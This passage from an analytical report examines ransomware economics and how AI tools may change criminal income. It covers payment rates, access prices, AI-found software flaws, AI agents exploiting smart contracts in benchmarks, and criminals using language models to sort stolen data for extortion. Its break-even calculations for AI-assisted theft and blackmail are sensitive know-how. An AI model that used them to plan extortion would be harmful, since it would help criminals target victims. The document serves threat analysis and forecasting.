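| Edition | Attacks that encrypted data | Paid, of those encrypted | Paid, of all attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 76% | 46% | 35% |
| 2024 | 70% | 56% | 39% |
| 2025 | 50% | 49% | 25% |
| 2026 | 56% | 48% | 27% |

Victims with encrypted data have paid about half the time throughout. The overall payment rate fell because attackers encrypted data less often. A forecaster who counts every break-in as a success should therefore use 27%. Using 48% would overstate income by nearly 80%, because that rate excludes attacks that defenders stopped before encryption. The 27% is slightly too low, since 2% of the organisations faced a ransom demand without encryption and Sophos gives no payment rate for them.

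The survey's median payment, $769,000 among 530 payers, is the highest of any series here. Vanson Bourne interviewed only organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, which leaves out the small firms that bring Chainalysis's median down. Respondents also reported the payments themselves, and nobody checked their answers against payment records.

Proofpoint, an email security company, found that 54% of extorted organisations worldwide paid, and 58% in Britain. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) reports these results but gives no sample size or definition of "extorted". If Proofpoint excluded attacks that victims stopped early, its 54% can be compared with Sophos's 48%, and the two surveys roughly agree.

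### Counting victims from leak sites

Many payment rates are based on victim counts from criminals' leak sites, but analysts who monitor these sites get different totals. GuidePoint Security's *Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) counted 4,414 victims in the first half of 2026. For the same months, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 6,256, or 42% more. If 1,236 victims had paid, the payment rate would be 28% on GuidePoint's count and 20% on Flashpoint's.

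Criminals also lie on these sites. The response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several groups reposted old victims or copied names from other groups' sites in 2025. Such false claims make the payment rate look lower than it is. But criminals post victims mainly to punish refusal, so a company that pays quickly may never appear, and leaving it out makes the rate look higher.

GuidePoint's figures for Qilin, the group that claimed the most victims in the spring of 2026, illustrate the problem. They use payment data from TRM Labs, another blockchain-tracing company. Qilin claimed 326 victims and received 65 payments in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it claimed 659 victims and received 43 payments. The ratio of payments to claimed victims fell from 20% to under 7%. Payments attributed to Qilin later can't explain the fall, because even a 24% upward revision would raise the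 latest rate only to about 8%. GuidePoint suggests that many of Qilin's newer attacks did too little damage to force a payment, perhaps because less experienced affiliates carried them out. Invented or exaggerated claims would produce the same pattern.

A single group's income is a poor guide to the whole trade. Payments to Akira, another large group, fell from about $42 million to $8.7 million between the same two half-years. GuidePoint attributes this to the end of one campaign that had exploited a flaw in a widely used security product. It gives Akira's average payment in early 2025 as $413,000, but its own totals imply about $538,000. It also notes that payments lag attacks by months, so they show how well a group was doing earlier.

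### Why victims refuse

Victims with good backups don't need to buy a key to unlock their data. In Sophos's survey, 66% of organisations with encrypted data restored it from backups, up from 54% a year before. GuidePoint finds from its work with victims that they are now willing to pay only when the attackers have destroyed their backups and a settlement is the only way to recover.

The criminals' promise not to publish stolen data has also lost much of its value, because organisations that lose personal data often have a legal duty to notify regulators and the people affected. Coveware says that paying rarely removes that duty.

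Many lawyers and response firms had advised LockBit's victims to trust the group to delete their data, until a 2024 police operation showed that it had not done so. In June 2026, criminals stole customer records through Klue, a software company. Someone reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but Coveware says a different criminal group turned out to have the victims' names and samples of the data. Leaked chats from the Silent Ransom Group then identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents private. According to Proofpoint, 22% of British victims who paid faced another extortion attempt.

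The law can also stop a payment. GuidePoint notes that sanctions have significantly limited LockBit's ability to collect money from American victims.

Coveware's estimates suggest that confidence in the promise has fallen. It estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in a data-only campaign by the group Cl0p in 2021, compared with 19% in data-only cases in the third quarter of 2025 and 15% in the spring of 2026. The comparison is loose because the Cl0p figure covers only one campaign.

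Some victims still have good reason to pay. A law firm may lose clients if their secrets leak. In Sophos's survey, 72% of local and state governments with encrypted data paid, compared with 32% of retailers. Sophos suggests that public bodies are under more pressure to restore services quickly.

The falling value of the promise affects which method criminals choose. GuidePoint expects data-only extortion to keep gaining ground because it is cheaper and quieter than encryption. Coveware, based on payment rates, thinks some groups may go back to locking data. If giving up encryption cut the payment rate from 20% to 15%, the group in the previous section's example would lose $7,000 per victim. The change would be profitable only if it saved more than $7,000 of the $10,000 labour cost, or let the group attack many more victims with the same people.

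### The price of access

The average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,427 in the first quarter of 2023 to $439 in the first quarter of 2026, the cybercrime prevention firm Darkweb IQ told Chainalysis. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to automation, AI-assisted tools and a large supply of stolen logins. Much of the cheap access is hard to use, however, and access that gives control of a whole company network still sells for more. The average may therefore have fallen partly because sellers now offer more poor-quality access.

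The buyer saves only about $1,000 a victim, while the group in the example expects to collect $28,000 from each one. The advertised price also excludes any share of the ransom, and Volkov's share was worth far more than his fee. Chainalysis traced at least $14 million to access sellers in 2025 and 58 times as much to ransoms, though some of those sellers' customers were not ransomware groups.

Payments to access sellers may be more useful as an early warning. Chainalysis looked at the days in 2025 when sellers received the most money and found that ransom payments, and later claims of US victims, ran above average over the next 30 days.

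### Which series suits which question

| Question | Series to use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does extorting a typical mid-sized company pay? | Coveware's payment rate and median, over several quarters | Few cases, all from victims who sought help |
| Is total ransomware income growing? | Chainalysis's first estimates, year against year | Misses payments that nobody has traced |
| How much does encryption add to the chance of payment? | Sophos's rates, before and after encryption | Self-reported; no firms under 100 staff |
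| Are victims in general refusing more often? | Verizon's yearly rate | Slow, with data ending in November 2025 |
| Are the private totals plausible? | FinCEN's bank reports | Ends in 2024 and includes attempted payments |

Forecasters should take the payment rate and the payment size from the same series. Attackers' average income per victim is about $16,700 using Chainalysis's figures for 2025 (28% of $59,556) and about $208,000 using Sophos's (27% of $769,000). Both estimates use median payments, which understate income when a few payments are very large. The payment rates are nearly the same, so almost all of the twelvefold gap comes from the size of the payments.

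## Which step limits what criminals earn

A bottleneck is the step whose capacity limits total income. Every extorted victim must pass through entry, theft or encryption, and negotiation, so a group with enough negotiators for 20 victims a month earns nothing extra by breaking into 40.

The profit equation does not show this, because it lets each term change independently. Suppose the group in the invented example has only 2,000 hours to work with, enough for 20 victims at 100 hours each. Doubling its chance of getting in would let it reach those 20 victims with 500 attempts instead of 1,000, which saves $2,500. That adds very little to its profit, because labour is the bottleneck and the group has no hours left for more victims.

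With the tool that cuts labour by 90%, the same 2,000 hours cover 200 victims:

| Change | Victims handled | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $305,000 |
| Chance of getting in doubles | 20 | $307,500 |
| Labour per victim falls by 90% | 20 | $485,000 |
| Both changes | 40 | $1,025,000 |
| Labour falls by 90% and the group makes 10,000 attempts | 200 | $5,300,000 |

Doubling the chance of getting in adds $2,500 to the group's profit without the tool and $540,000 with it, because getting in becomes the limiting step once labour is plentiful. A forecaster who values each AI capability separately will miss this effect. The last row also holds only if the group can find 10,000 suitable targets and the extra 180 victims pay as readily as the first 20.

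A barrier to entry, by contrast, stops newcomers from starting. Removing one brings in more criminals but does not make the existing groups richer. Saturation limits what the trade as a whole can earn, because when criminals compete for the same victims, a better tool mostly lets one group take income from another. Breaking into a company network is a barrier for a beginner but not a bottleneck for a group that can buy access for $1,000. AI that breaks into networks could therefore bring in many new criminals while adding little to what experienced ones earn.

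### Six stages of a criminal business

Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, in *Silicon den*, treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and ask how a new kind of crime starts, grows and stops growing. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, summarise the framework as six stages. Collier worked on both papers. The table applies the stages to ransomware.

| Stage | Meaning | In ransomware |
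|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | What has to exist before the crime is possible | Cryptocurrency, and organisations that cannot work without their data |
| Barriers to entry | Skills or resources a beginner needs | Writing the software, getting into a network |
| Paths to scale | Ways to grow beyond the first experiments | Renting the software to affiliates |
| Bottlenecks | What holds back growth | Skilled labour, and victims' willingness to pay |
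| Defenders | Weak or frustrated opposition | Many organisations with poor security |
| Saturation | Hard limits, including competition for resources | Rival groups seeking the same affiliates and victims |

The stages help classify AI capabilities. A chatbot that explains hacking to a beginner lowers a barrier, while one that reads stolen documents may ease a bottleneck. Only the second should raise the income of existing criminal groups.

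Criminals also lack outside finance. In a post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, a co-author of the paper points out that a malware gang cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to pay for new products out of its profits. This favours AI that a group can rent for a few dollars at a time over AI that it would have to spend months developing. Hughes and colleagues add that the criminal underground rarely invents new technology and is much better at adapting what companies and governments have built and making money from it.

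According to Hughes and colleagues, a main obstacle to growth for many kinds of cybercrime is automating the "boring" work of administration, cashing out and dealing with customers. Police and payment companies deliberately make that work harder, and tests of hacking skill don't measure it.

The framework comes from case studies and does not measure anything, so a forecaster needs other evidence to find the bottleneck. One clue is unused stock. For example, a hacker in the Yanluowang chats had working logins but nobody to use them. Another clue is a falling price, such as the price of network access since 2023. The most informative evidence is how income changes when one step suddenly becomes much easier.

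### Cl0p's five mass thefts

The criminal group Cl0p has made entry much easier five times, each time by obtaining a zero-day in business software that many organisations used. It stole data from as many of them as it could and demanded payment from each one separately, without encrypting anything. For most of these campaigns, Coveware has estimated the share of victims that paid, and multiplying those shares by its victim counts gives a rough number of payers.

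| Campaign | Organisations affected | Payment rate | Implied payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | 100 or more | about 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | about 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | about 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | several hundred | no payments recorded | none recorded |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | not estimated | among the lowest | unknown |

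MOVEit may have had the most paying victims despite its low payment rate. If they paid as much each as Accellion's did, Cl0p earned two to three times as much from MOVEit as from Accellion. Access to more victims would then have brought in more money, but by much less than the increase in victims. MOVEit affected about 20 times as many organisations as GoAnywhere but had only about two and a half times as many paying victims. At GoAnywhere's payment rate, 400 to 600 MOVEit victims would have paid.

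Coveware thinks Cl0p probably earned tens of millions of dollars from the Accellion campaign, and the exploit reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand. If the figures were $20 million and $300,000, an AI system that found the flaw for free would have saved Cl0p 1.5% of its income. In the Cleo campaign, saving the same amount might have decided whether Cl0p lost money, so cheap flaws could encourage criminals to repeat a campaign they expect to pay badly.

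The payer counts are uncertain. Coveware's statistics come only from cases it handled, and its victim count for MOVEit includes organisations that the theft affected indirectly, some of which Cl0p may never have contacted. Some Cleo victims may also have paid even though no payments were recorded. If Coveware had handled 20 Cleo cases, it would have had a 5% chance of seeing no payments even if the true payment rate were 14%. The fall from 2021 to 2025 is too large for these problems to explain, but the exact numbers are not reliable.

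The fall has two possible explanations, with different implications for AI. One is that Cl0p had too few people to deal with so many victims. Lyne and MacColl mention signs that the number of MOVEit victims caused the group operational difficulties. If this was the main problem, AI that could write to victims, answer their questions and negotiate would have raised Cl0p's income considerably.

The other explanation is that victims no longer saw much value in paying Cl0p. Coveware notes that many MOVEit victims could work out which data had been stolen, and that the Cleo data was not very sensitive. Neither reason applied to the Oracle victims, who generally could not tell what was missing and whose data was often sensitive, yet few of them even entered into talks. Coveware attributes this to companies having learned how little a payment achieves (see "How many victims pay, and how much").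 Talks had also become riskier because some criminals harass executives, for instance by making false emergency calls that send armed police to the executives' homes.

The second explanation fits better. The Cleo campaign had far fewer victims than MOVEit, so Cl0p should have found it easier to manage, but Coveware recorded no payments. In the Oracle campaign, victims did not reply, which a shortage of negotiators cannot explain. Payments to other groups were also the exception after the Snowflake-related thefts of 2024 and the customer database thefts of 2025, which investigators largely attribute to Shiny Hunters.

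A refusal of this kind resembles saturation, because all data-only extortionists sell the same promise and each one who breaks it makes it less valuable for all of them. An AI tool that made one group's threats more convincing might help that group for a while, but it would not restore trust in the promise.

### The argument that access was never the limit

Lyne and MacColl use the MOVEit case in a broader argument against the "vulnpocalypse", the fear that AI will find so many software flaws that criminals overwhelm defenders. They argue that poorly defended victims are so plentiful that access does not limit criminals' business today, and that flaws found by tools such as Anthropic's Mythos model are unlikely to change the number of ransomware victims much. They expect AI to matter more after the break-in (see "Using AI to get more money out of stolen data").

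The argument depends on all access being roughly alike, but Akira's income suggests otherwise. GuidePoint attributes the large fall in that income to the end of a campaign built on one flaw. If other access had been just as good, Akira could have switched to it and kept most of the income. Some of the fall may have other causes, but the flaw seems to have been worth tens of millions of dollars to the group in half a year.

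Ordinary access, such as a stolen password for one small company, is plentiful, but criminals rarely get enough control to seriously damage many organisations that can afford large ransoms. The MOVEit flaw gave Cl0p access to many organisations but no way to stop them from working. A flaw in a security product can give criminals both wide access and the control to disrupt their victims. AI that finds more flaws of that kind could increase extortion income, even though cheaper access in general would not.

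### What Google's figures show

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, covers both reported flaws and those that attackers use. Google sells AI models and security services, so it benefits if people believe that AI is transforming attacks and that companies need help. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August.

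Attackers exploited about 70% more flaws per month in the first eight months of 2026 than in 2025. Greig (2026), in *Google*, gives totals of 141 for those eight months and 127 for all of 2025. The monthly averages in the table separate zero-days from flaws that the software's maker had already disclosed. The last row is the difference between the other two.

| Flaws exploited per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
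|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Already disclosed | about 2.5 | about 7 |

Most of the growth came from attackers using known flaws before owners had installed the fix. Google suggests that AI may be helping attackers compare old and new versions of a program to work out what the fix repaired. Zero-days jumped to 22 in August, but one month is too little to show whether this is the start of a trend. Without August, the 2026 average would be about nine a month, hardly more than in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group had earlier counted 90 zero-days for 2025, which was within the range of recent years.

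If AI has made exploits cheaper, the model of Allodi and colleagues would predict the growth in the use of known flaws. But if criminals already have plenty of access, it is less clear why they would use more of these flaws. They may be replacing ways in that owners have closed, which would leave their income unchanged. Some of the attackers may not be extortionists, since Google's count also includes spies, whose choices are weak evidence about profit.

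Competition among attackers can quickly use up a new flaw. Hacktron AI, an autonomous AI research agent, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software. Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more within seven days. All six were after the same shrinking number of unpatched machines. Attackers may be exploiting known flaws faster partly because each must speed up to keep its share. That would increase the number of exploited flaws more than the attackers' total income.

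Most flaws never attract attackers. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that VulnCheck attributed 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its flaw-hunting programme, but only 126 had become entries in the public catalogue of flaws. So far, a large increase in discovery has led to a much smaller increase in use.

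The flaws that AI finds may still be more useful to attackers than the average flaw. Google judged that half of those it thought AI had discovered would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. It attributes the difference largely to researchers pointing their agents at critical systems instead of scanning everything. Public records also miss many AI discoveries. Google calls the exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator and does not claim an established trend. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that monthly disclosures of high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, which was still only 3% of the total.

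These figures only partly test Lyne and MacColl's argument, because they count flaws rather than money. Payment data for early 2026 give the argument some support. While exploitation was rising, Akira's income collapsed and the number of payments to Qilin, then the most active group, fell by a third. But two groups do not represent the whole trade, and payments arrive months after the attacks. If total ransom income clearly rises in 2026 or 2027 without a rise in the payment rate or the typical payment, that would be good evidence that access had been limiting criminals' income after all.

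### Crimes in which nobody has to agree to pay

Lyne and MacColl's argument concerns extortion, but some criminals can profit from a flaw without negotiating with victims or persuading them to do anything. For example, Google saw attackers use the BeyondTrust flaw to install cryptominers, programs that use a victim's computers to generate cryptocurrency for the attacker.

The price of an exploit matters far more in cryptomining. Suppose a criminal earns $20 from each infected computer before the owner removes the mining program. If the exploit costs $300,000, the criminal must infect 15,000 computers to break even. If an AI agent can produce the exploit for $1,000, 50 computers are enough. The same $299,000 saving would have made little difference to Cl0p's profit from its Accellion attacks.

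Some criminals evidently still want new flaws. In May 2026 Google reported a zero-day that it believes a criminal group built with AI. According to The Next Web, the group had a record of mass exploitation and was planning another campaign, which Google's discovery prevented. This is hard to reconcile with the view that access has no value, although one group may not be typical, and Cl0p was obtaining zero-days long before AI could help. Nobody outside the group knows how it planned to make money from the flaw.

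### Stealing from cryptocurrency contracts

Theft from smart contracts contrasts most clearly with extortion because the exploit itself produces the income. Anyone can read the code of many of these blockchain programs, and a flaw in one can let an attacker take the money it holds.

In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how much AI agents could steal in this way. Anthropic, which sells some of the models they tested, supported the project. Their benchmark contains 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agents had up to an hour to attack each one on a simulated copy of the blockchain. Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

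Since the models might have read about older thefts during training, Xiao and colleagues separately tested them on contracts attacked after their training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, worth up to $4.6 million. Two contracts made up 92% of that sum, so the other 17 averaged about $22,000 each. Over the preceding year, the amount the best models could take had doubled about every 1.3 months.

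These sums are income before expenses. The benchmark includes only contracts with a known flaw, but a real thief also has to search through many sound ones. Xiao and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on contracts with no known flaws. They started with more than 9.4 million contracts put on one blockchain over six months and kept the 2,849 that met several conditions, including having at least $1,000 available for trading. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total.

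| GPT-5's search of 2,849 contracts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of examining one contract | $1.22 |
| Total cost | $3,476 |
| Cost per flaw found | $1,738 |
| Average income per flaw | $1,847 |
| Average profit per flaw | $109 |

The whole search made a profit of only $218, and a laundering fee of more than about 6% would have turned it into a loss. But nearly all of the cost came from attempts, which AI is making cheaper. The number of tokens (the small units of text that models process) needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. If the cost of the whole search fell by as much, the profit would rise roughly twelvefold, to about $2,650. In the extortion example, even making attempts free raised profit by less than 2%.

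The later *CyberChainBench*, from June 2026, tests newer models. DeepSeek V4, which costs $0.37 a case, made $44.7 million in simulated profit. GPT-5.5 did better on cases of medium difficulty, scoring 50.5% to DeepSeek's 36.9%, but had no advantage on simple ones. Comparing the $44.7 million with the $0.37 a case would overstate a real thief's profit, because the benchmark again uses contracts known to be vulnerable and so leaves out the cost of finding them. In the search by Xiao and colleagues, that cost used up 94% of the income.

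As the search gets cheaper, the amount of money in vulnerable contracts will limit income. Even a free search of those 2,849 contracts would have earned only $3,694. Xiao and colleagues found that the income from an exploit depended mainly on how much money the contract held at the time, and hardly at all on how complex the attack was. One of the two new flaws was worth about $2,500 when the agents found it, but would have been worth nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, when the contract held more.

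Thieves also compete for the available money. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money exposed by the other flaw and returned it to its owners. Once many people run the same cheap agents, the income will go to whoever exploits a flaw first, and developers can use the agents to find flaws before they publish a contract. AI theft from smart contracts should therefore spread early, because AI eases the step that limits income, and then level off.

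In 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Barker (2026), in *Binance hack*, calls it the biggest heist in history. They took more than 11 times the simulated takings from all 207 contracts in Xiao and colleagues' benchmark. The attackers did not use a flaw in a public contract, and Binance says they spent months working through its staff and internal systems before they reached a company wallet (EconoTimes, *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *Binance says it's in 'very strong' health after record $6.3B hack*, reports that the company has replenished 95% of the assets. The FBI blames North Korea, which denies it (see "Attackers who do not work for profit").

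That theft also didn't require a victim to agree to a payment, but the thieves could not have done it with a cheap search of public code. It took months of work on one well-defended company, and few companies hold that much money. AI would ease this bottleneck only if agents could do that work themselves without getting caught. AISI's simulated networks come closer to testing that ability than the smart-contract benchmarks do, although no security team was monitoring them.

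## Using AI to get more money out of stolen data

Extortionists can't spend stolen files the way thieves can spend stolen cryptocurrency. In their RUSI commentary, Lyne and MacColl argue that AI may first change the ransomware business by helping criminals make money from this data. Criminals have stolen enormous amounts of it since double extortion became normal around 2022. Storage is cheap, so they have probably kept most of it, but they lack the staff and the English skills to read it. If reading is a bottleneck, the profit model predicts that criminals will adopt AI that reads stolen files for them. This is the model's most specific forecast of what criminals will adopt, so it is a good one to test.

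### Why unsorted files are worth little

Attackers often copy whole databases with automated scripts, without choosing what to take. *Leak Bazaar* (Harper, 2026) describes the result as mostly noise, such as system files, duplicates, outdated records and damaged exports. Even a database full of financial records may be useless to someone without the software to open and interpret it.

A group that has not read the files it stole can't tell the victim how much publishing them would cost. Such groups usually base their demands on the victim's size, which they often look up in business databases such as Crunchbase or ZoomInfo, according to GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026). A few groups do read the files. Anubis, for example, then publishes long articles about its victims, but this takes more labour per victim.

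Unread files are also hard to sell. Rapid7, a security company, describes groups that auction a victim's data when negotiations fail, sometimes offering part of it to suit a buyer's interests or budget. They usually publish whatever doesn't sell, which earns them nothing directly.

A group that knew what its stolen files contained could demand more, persuade more victims to pay, or sell the files of those who refuse. In the invented example for the profit equation, the average victim brings in $28,000 after splits and laundering. Raising payments by 10% would add $2,800 to that, and so would raising the payment rate from 20% to 22%. Resale would bring in money from the files of the 80% of victims who pay nothing. None of this works if the files contain little of interest, as Coveware thought was true of most of the data from Cl0p's Cleo campaign.

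### What it cost to search Enron's email

In 2025, Carlini and colleagues measured the cost of this kind of reading on a public archive of half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of the energy company Enron. They first searched for passwords. A standard data-loss-prevention tool, which companies use to stop secrets leaving their networks, found just over 300, with a precision (the share of flagged items that were passwords) of just under 70%. A language model found more than 600, with a precision above 95%. The standard tool cost $1.50 to run, and the cheapest language models cost $60 to $100.

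The language model therefore found twice as many passwords for at least 40 times the price. Carlini and colleagues calculate that using it is profitable if a password is worth more than $0.40 to the criminal, or a credit card number more than $4.48. Dividing the extra cost by the roughly 300 extra passwords gives $0.20 to $0.33 each, so their password figure is slightly conservative.

Their calculation also assumes that weeding out false alarms costs nothing. The standard tool produced roughly 100 more false alarms than the language model. If each took a minute to dismiss, at the $100 an hour used earlier for an attacker's time, the extra work would cost about $160. That is more than the whole cost of the language model, so using it would save money even if the extra passwords were worthless.

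Carlini and colleagues also ran broader searches, on Enron's data and on a large collection of web images. The cost per find is the total cost divided by the number of finds.

| What the language model looked for | Total cost | Finds | Cost per find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords in Enron's emails | $60–$100 | over 600 | $0.10–$0.17 |
| Incriminating talk in 680 Enron audio recordings | up to $15 | 3 | up to $5 |
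| Private financial documents among a million web images | about $10,000 | 12 | about $830 |
| Compromising facts about individual Enron employees | several thousand dollars | 1 | several thousand dollars |

The recordings come closest to what an extortionist wants from a company. Finding evidence of apparent market manipulation cost $5, far less than a typical ransom. Searching for facts about individuals was expensive because only the best model tested could do it reliably. That search identified one employee who was having an affair.

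Suppose that search cost $3,000, 15% of people in that position would pay, and the criminal kept 70% of the money. The break-even payment would be about $28,600, more than most private individuals could afford. If the search cost a tenth as much, the break-even payment would be about $2,900. Blackmailing employees one by one therefore made little sense at 2025 prices but may become profitable if costs fall (see "Which victims become worth attacking when costs fall").

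Prices have probably fallen since. GPT-4o-mini, one of the cheap models in the experiment, was better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. If prices fell a further tenfold, searching the Enron emails for passwords would cost between $6 and $10, and the break-even value of a password would be between 2 and 3 cents. If they fell 40- to 67-fold, the language model would be as cheap as the standard tool.

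Language models also removed most of the language barrier. Carlini and colleagues translated 1,000 of the documents into other languages and repeated the search. The standard tool's count fell to 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, while the language model's count varied by no more than 6% across all the languages. Language models should therefore help a group that can't read its victims' files.

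The number of finds is a less useful guide to modern data. Carlini and colleagues warn that people email passwords far less often now than in Enron's day. The Enron archive was also a tidy collection of text, unlike the jumble Harper describes.

### Groups that say they know what they stole

The best-documented user is FulcrumSec, a data-only extortion group that appeared in autumn 2025. During one negotiation, it explained to the victim in detail how records scattered across a very complex database could identify individual customers. GuidePoint Security infers that a language model did the analysis, because the work was beyond the group's usual ability and the negotiation was too short to do it by hand. GuidePoint also cites the unusually clear English, but this is weaker evidence because it notes elsewhere that the group sometimes uses British spelling and may include English speakers.

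FulcrumSec based its demand on the contents of the database instead of the victim's revenue, and GuidePoint thinks this gave FulcrumSec little reason to lower it. GuidePoint does not report whether the victim paid. Because it negotiates for victims, GuidePoint has an interest in presenting the criminals as better prepared than before.

In June 2026 FulcrumSec demanded $25 million from Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Uren reports that the group claimed to have 1.3 terabytes of data in 700,717 files, including details of five undisclosed drug programmes. The group said a team of AI agents had studied the company's private AI models, and that the stolen data could save a competitor three to five years of work.

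Even if reading one of those files cost 100 times as much as reading an Enron email, the whole set would cost between $8,400 and $14,000, less than 0.06% of the $25 million demand. In an earlier case, FulcrumSec claimed to have charged its analysis of files from the technology company Avnet to Avnet's own OpenAI account. The cost of reading stolen files is clearly not an obstacle for a group attacking large companies. The $25 million was an opening demand, though, and is weak evidence of what such a company would pay.

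Other groups make larger claims about their tools. *ИИ-вымогатели* (Самусенко, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reports that the group TITAN advertises its own AI for sorting stolen documents. TITAN says the tool finds the most embarrassing files and signs of tax evasion, calculates the most the victim can pay, and processes up to 700 gigabytes in under an hour. The newspaper's source was the security company Positive Technologies, which was repeating the criminals' own account. If all 700 gigabytes were text, the tool would have to read nearly 50 million tokens a second, far more than a criminal group could plausibly manage on its own machines. Either the tool skips most of the files or TITAN is exaggerating. In leaked chats, members of The Gentlemen discussed building something similar.

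A group can also use a language model to sound informed without reading anything. DragonForce, another ransomware group, has told victims that it employs lawyers. GuidePoint thinks this is almost certainly false and suspects the "lawyer" is a language model.

Lawyers at the firm Kennedys described a similar tactic in July 2026. *Ransomware's new AI tactic could inflate cyber claims* (Snape, 2026) reports that established groups had begun sending victims AI-written reports on their legal exposure. One report quoted the maximum possible fines without considering the kind of data involved or what regulators would take into account. The lawyers could not tell whether the criminals had the documents they described, and they said the practice was not yet widespread.

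These reports cost almost nothing and may frighten a company in the first days, before it knows what it has lost. But a victim that has heard about invented reports has more reason to doubt an accurate one, which weakens the position of a group that really has read the files. Kennedys also found that the folder names in the reports helped investigators work out where to look.

More groups seem to be trying this. The response firm Arete (2026) says that groups appeared to use AI more in the first half of the year to find valuable information in stolen data. In *Ransomware & IA*, Marchive (2026) reported in September that criminals were now using AI both to get value from stolen data and to carry out attacks. But in late August, Lyne and MacColl still saw limited evidence of wide adoption.

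### Leak Bazaar

On 25 March 2026 someone using the name Snow advertised a service called Leak Bazaar on a Russian-language criminal forum. It offers to use machine learning and human analysts to sort stolen corporate data, and to sell it in categories such as unpublished financial results, research and personal records. The supplier of the data gets 70% of the price and the platform keeps the rest. Harper, of the security company Flare, analysed the advertisement.

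Suppliers can sell to one buyer at full price, after which the platform withdraws the data, or to many buyers at half price each, which earns more only if at least three people buy. Leak Bazaar wants at least 100 gigabytes of unpublished data, mostly in English, from companies with revenue above $10 million. Those conditions suggest that sorting still costs enough to rule out small or obscure victims. Snow also admitted that algorithms alone are not good enough and that staff must check the results.

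WatchGuard's *Leak Bazaar*, an entry in a security company's ransomware tracker, lists nine victims and amounts between $7,000 and $100,000. The median is $20,000, of which the supplier of the data would get $14,000. If a group could sell the files of one in ten victims who refused to pay, resale would add about $1,120 per victim to the $28,000 in the invented example, or 4%. If it could sell the files of every victim who refused, resale would add $11,200. WatchGuard records no completed sales, and some of the amounts may be demands made to the victims themselves.

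Resale could also cost a group money. A victim that knows there is a market for its files has more reason to fear that the criminals will sell them even after it pays. If that lowered the payment rate by one percentage point, the group would lose $1,400 per victim, more than it gained by selling one archive in ten. But some companies may fear a sale to a competitor more than publication, and pay to prevent it.

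Specialists doubted the service when it appeared. In The Record's *New criminal service plans to monetize data stolen by ransomware gangs*, MacColl said that studying each dataset in depth did not suit groups that rely on attacking many victims and accept that most will refuse to pay. He expected a significant market only if criminals' current ways of making money began to fail. Processing the data is expensive, and a buyer can test a stolen login before paying but has to trust the seller about a sorted archive. To address the lack of trust, Leak Bazaar runs its sales through a guarantor, a third party on another criminal forum.

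MacColl's first objection concerns time, which a language model can save. His second is less reassuring now that payment rates for data-only extortion have fallen close to record lows. By August, he and Lyne described better use of stolen data as the area with the most scope for AI, though they still said a secondary market would depend on such platforms proving sustainable.

### Can the victim afford more?

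The main argument against the prediction is that ransoms are already as high as victims can afford. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change ransomware attacks on firms with revenue of $10 million to $50 million. Some argued that AI would not raise the ransom much, because criminals already match their demands to the size of the company and a larger demand can put it out of business. Others thought AI could find ways to extract more, for instance by threatening harm to hospital patients.

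The experts disagreed even more about whether AI would make victims more likely to pay. Those who expected an effect mentioned more valuable data and better persuasion, especially by criminals whose first language isn't English. The sceptics replied that company policy often determines whether a victim pays and that professional negotiators would outperform an AI.

Murray and colleagues report a "strong consensus" that victims' finances and circumstances limit ransoms, but it came from language models that they had asked to play experts. The human experts disagreed about this. They were also judging AI by its scores on hacking tests, and many found it hard to infer from those scores whether it would be good at extortion.

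A simple model helps to separate the limits. A sensible victim would pay no more than the smaller of two amounts:

highest payment = the smaller of A and d × L

A is what the company can afford, L is the loss it expects if its files are published, and d is how much paying reduces the chance of that loss. Suppose a company can afford $2 million, expects to lose $5 million, and believes that paying lowers the chance of publication by 10 percentage points. It would pay up to $500,000. If a sorted list of its files convinced it that the loss would be $10 million, it would pay up to $1 million, or up to $600,000 if that were all it could afford.

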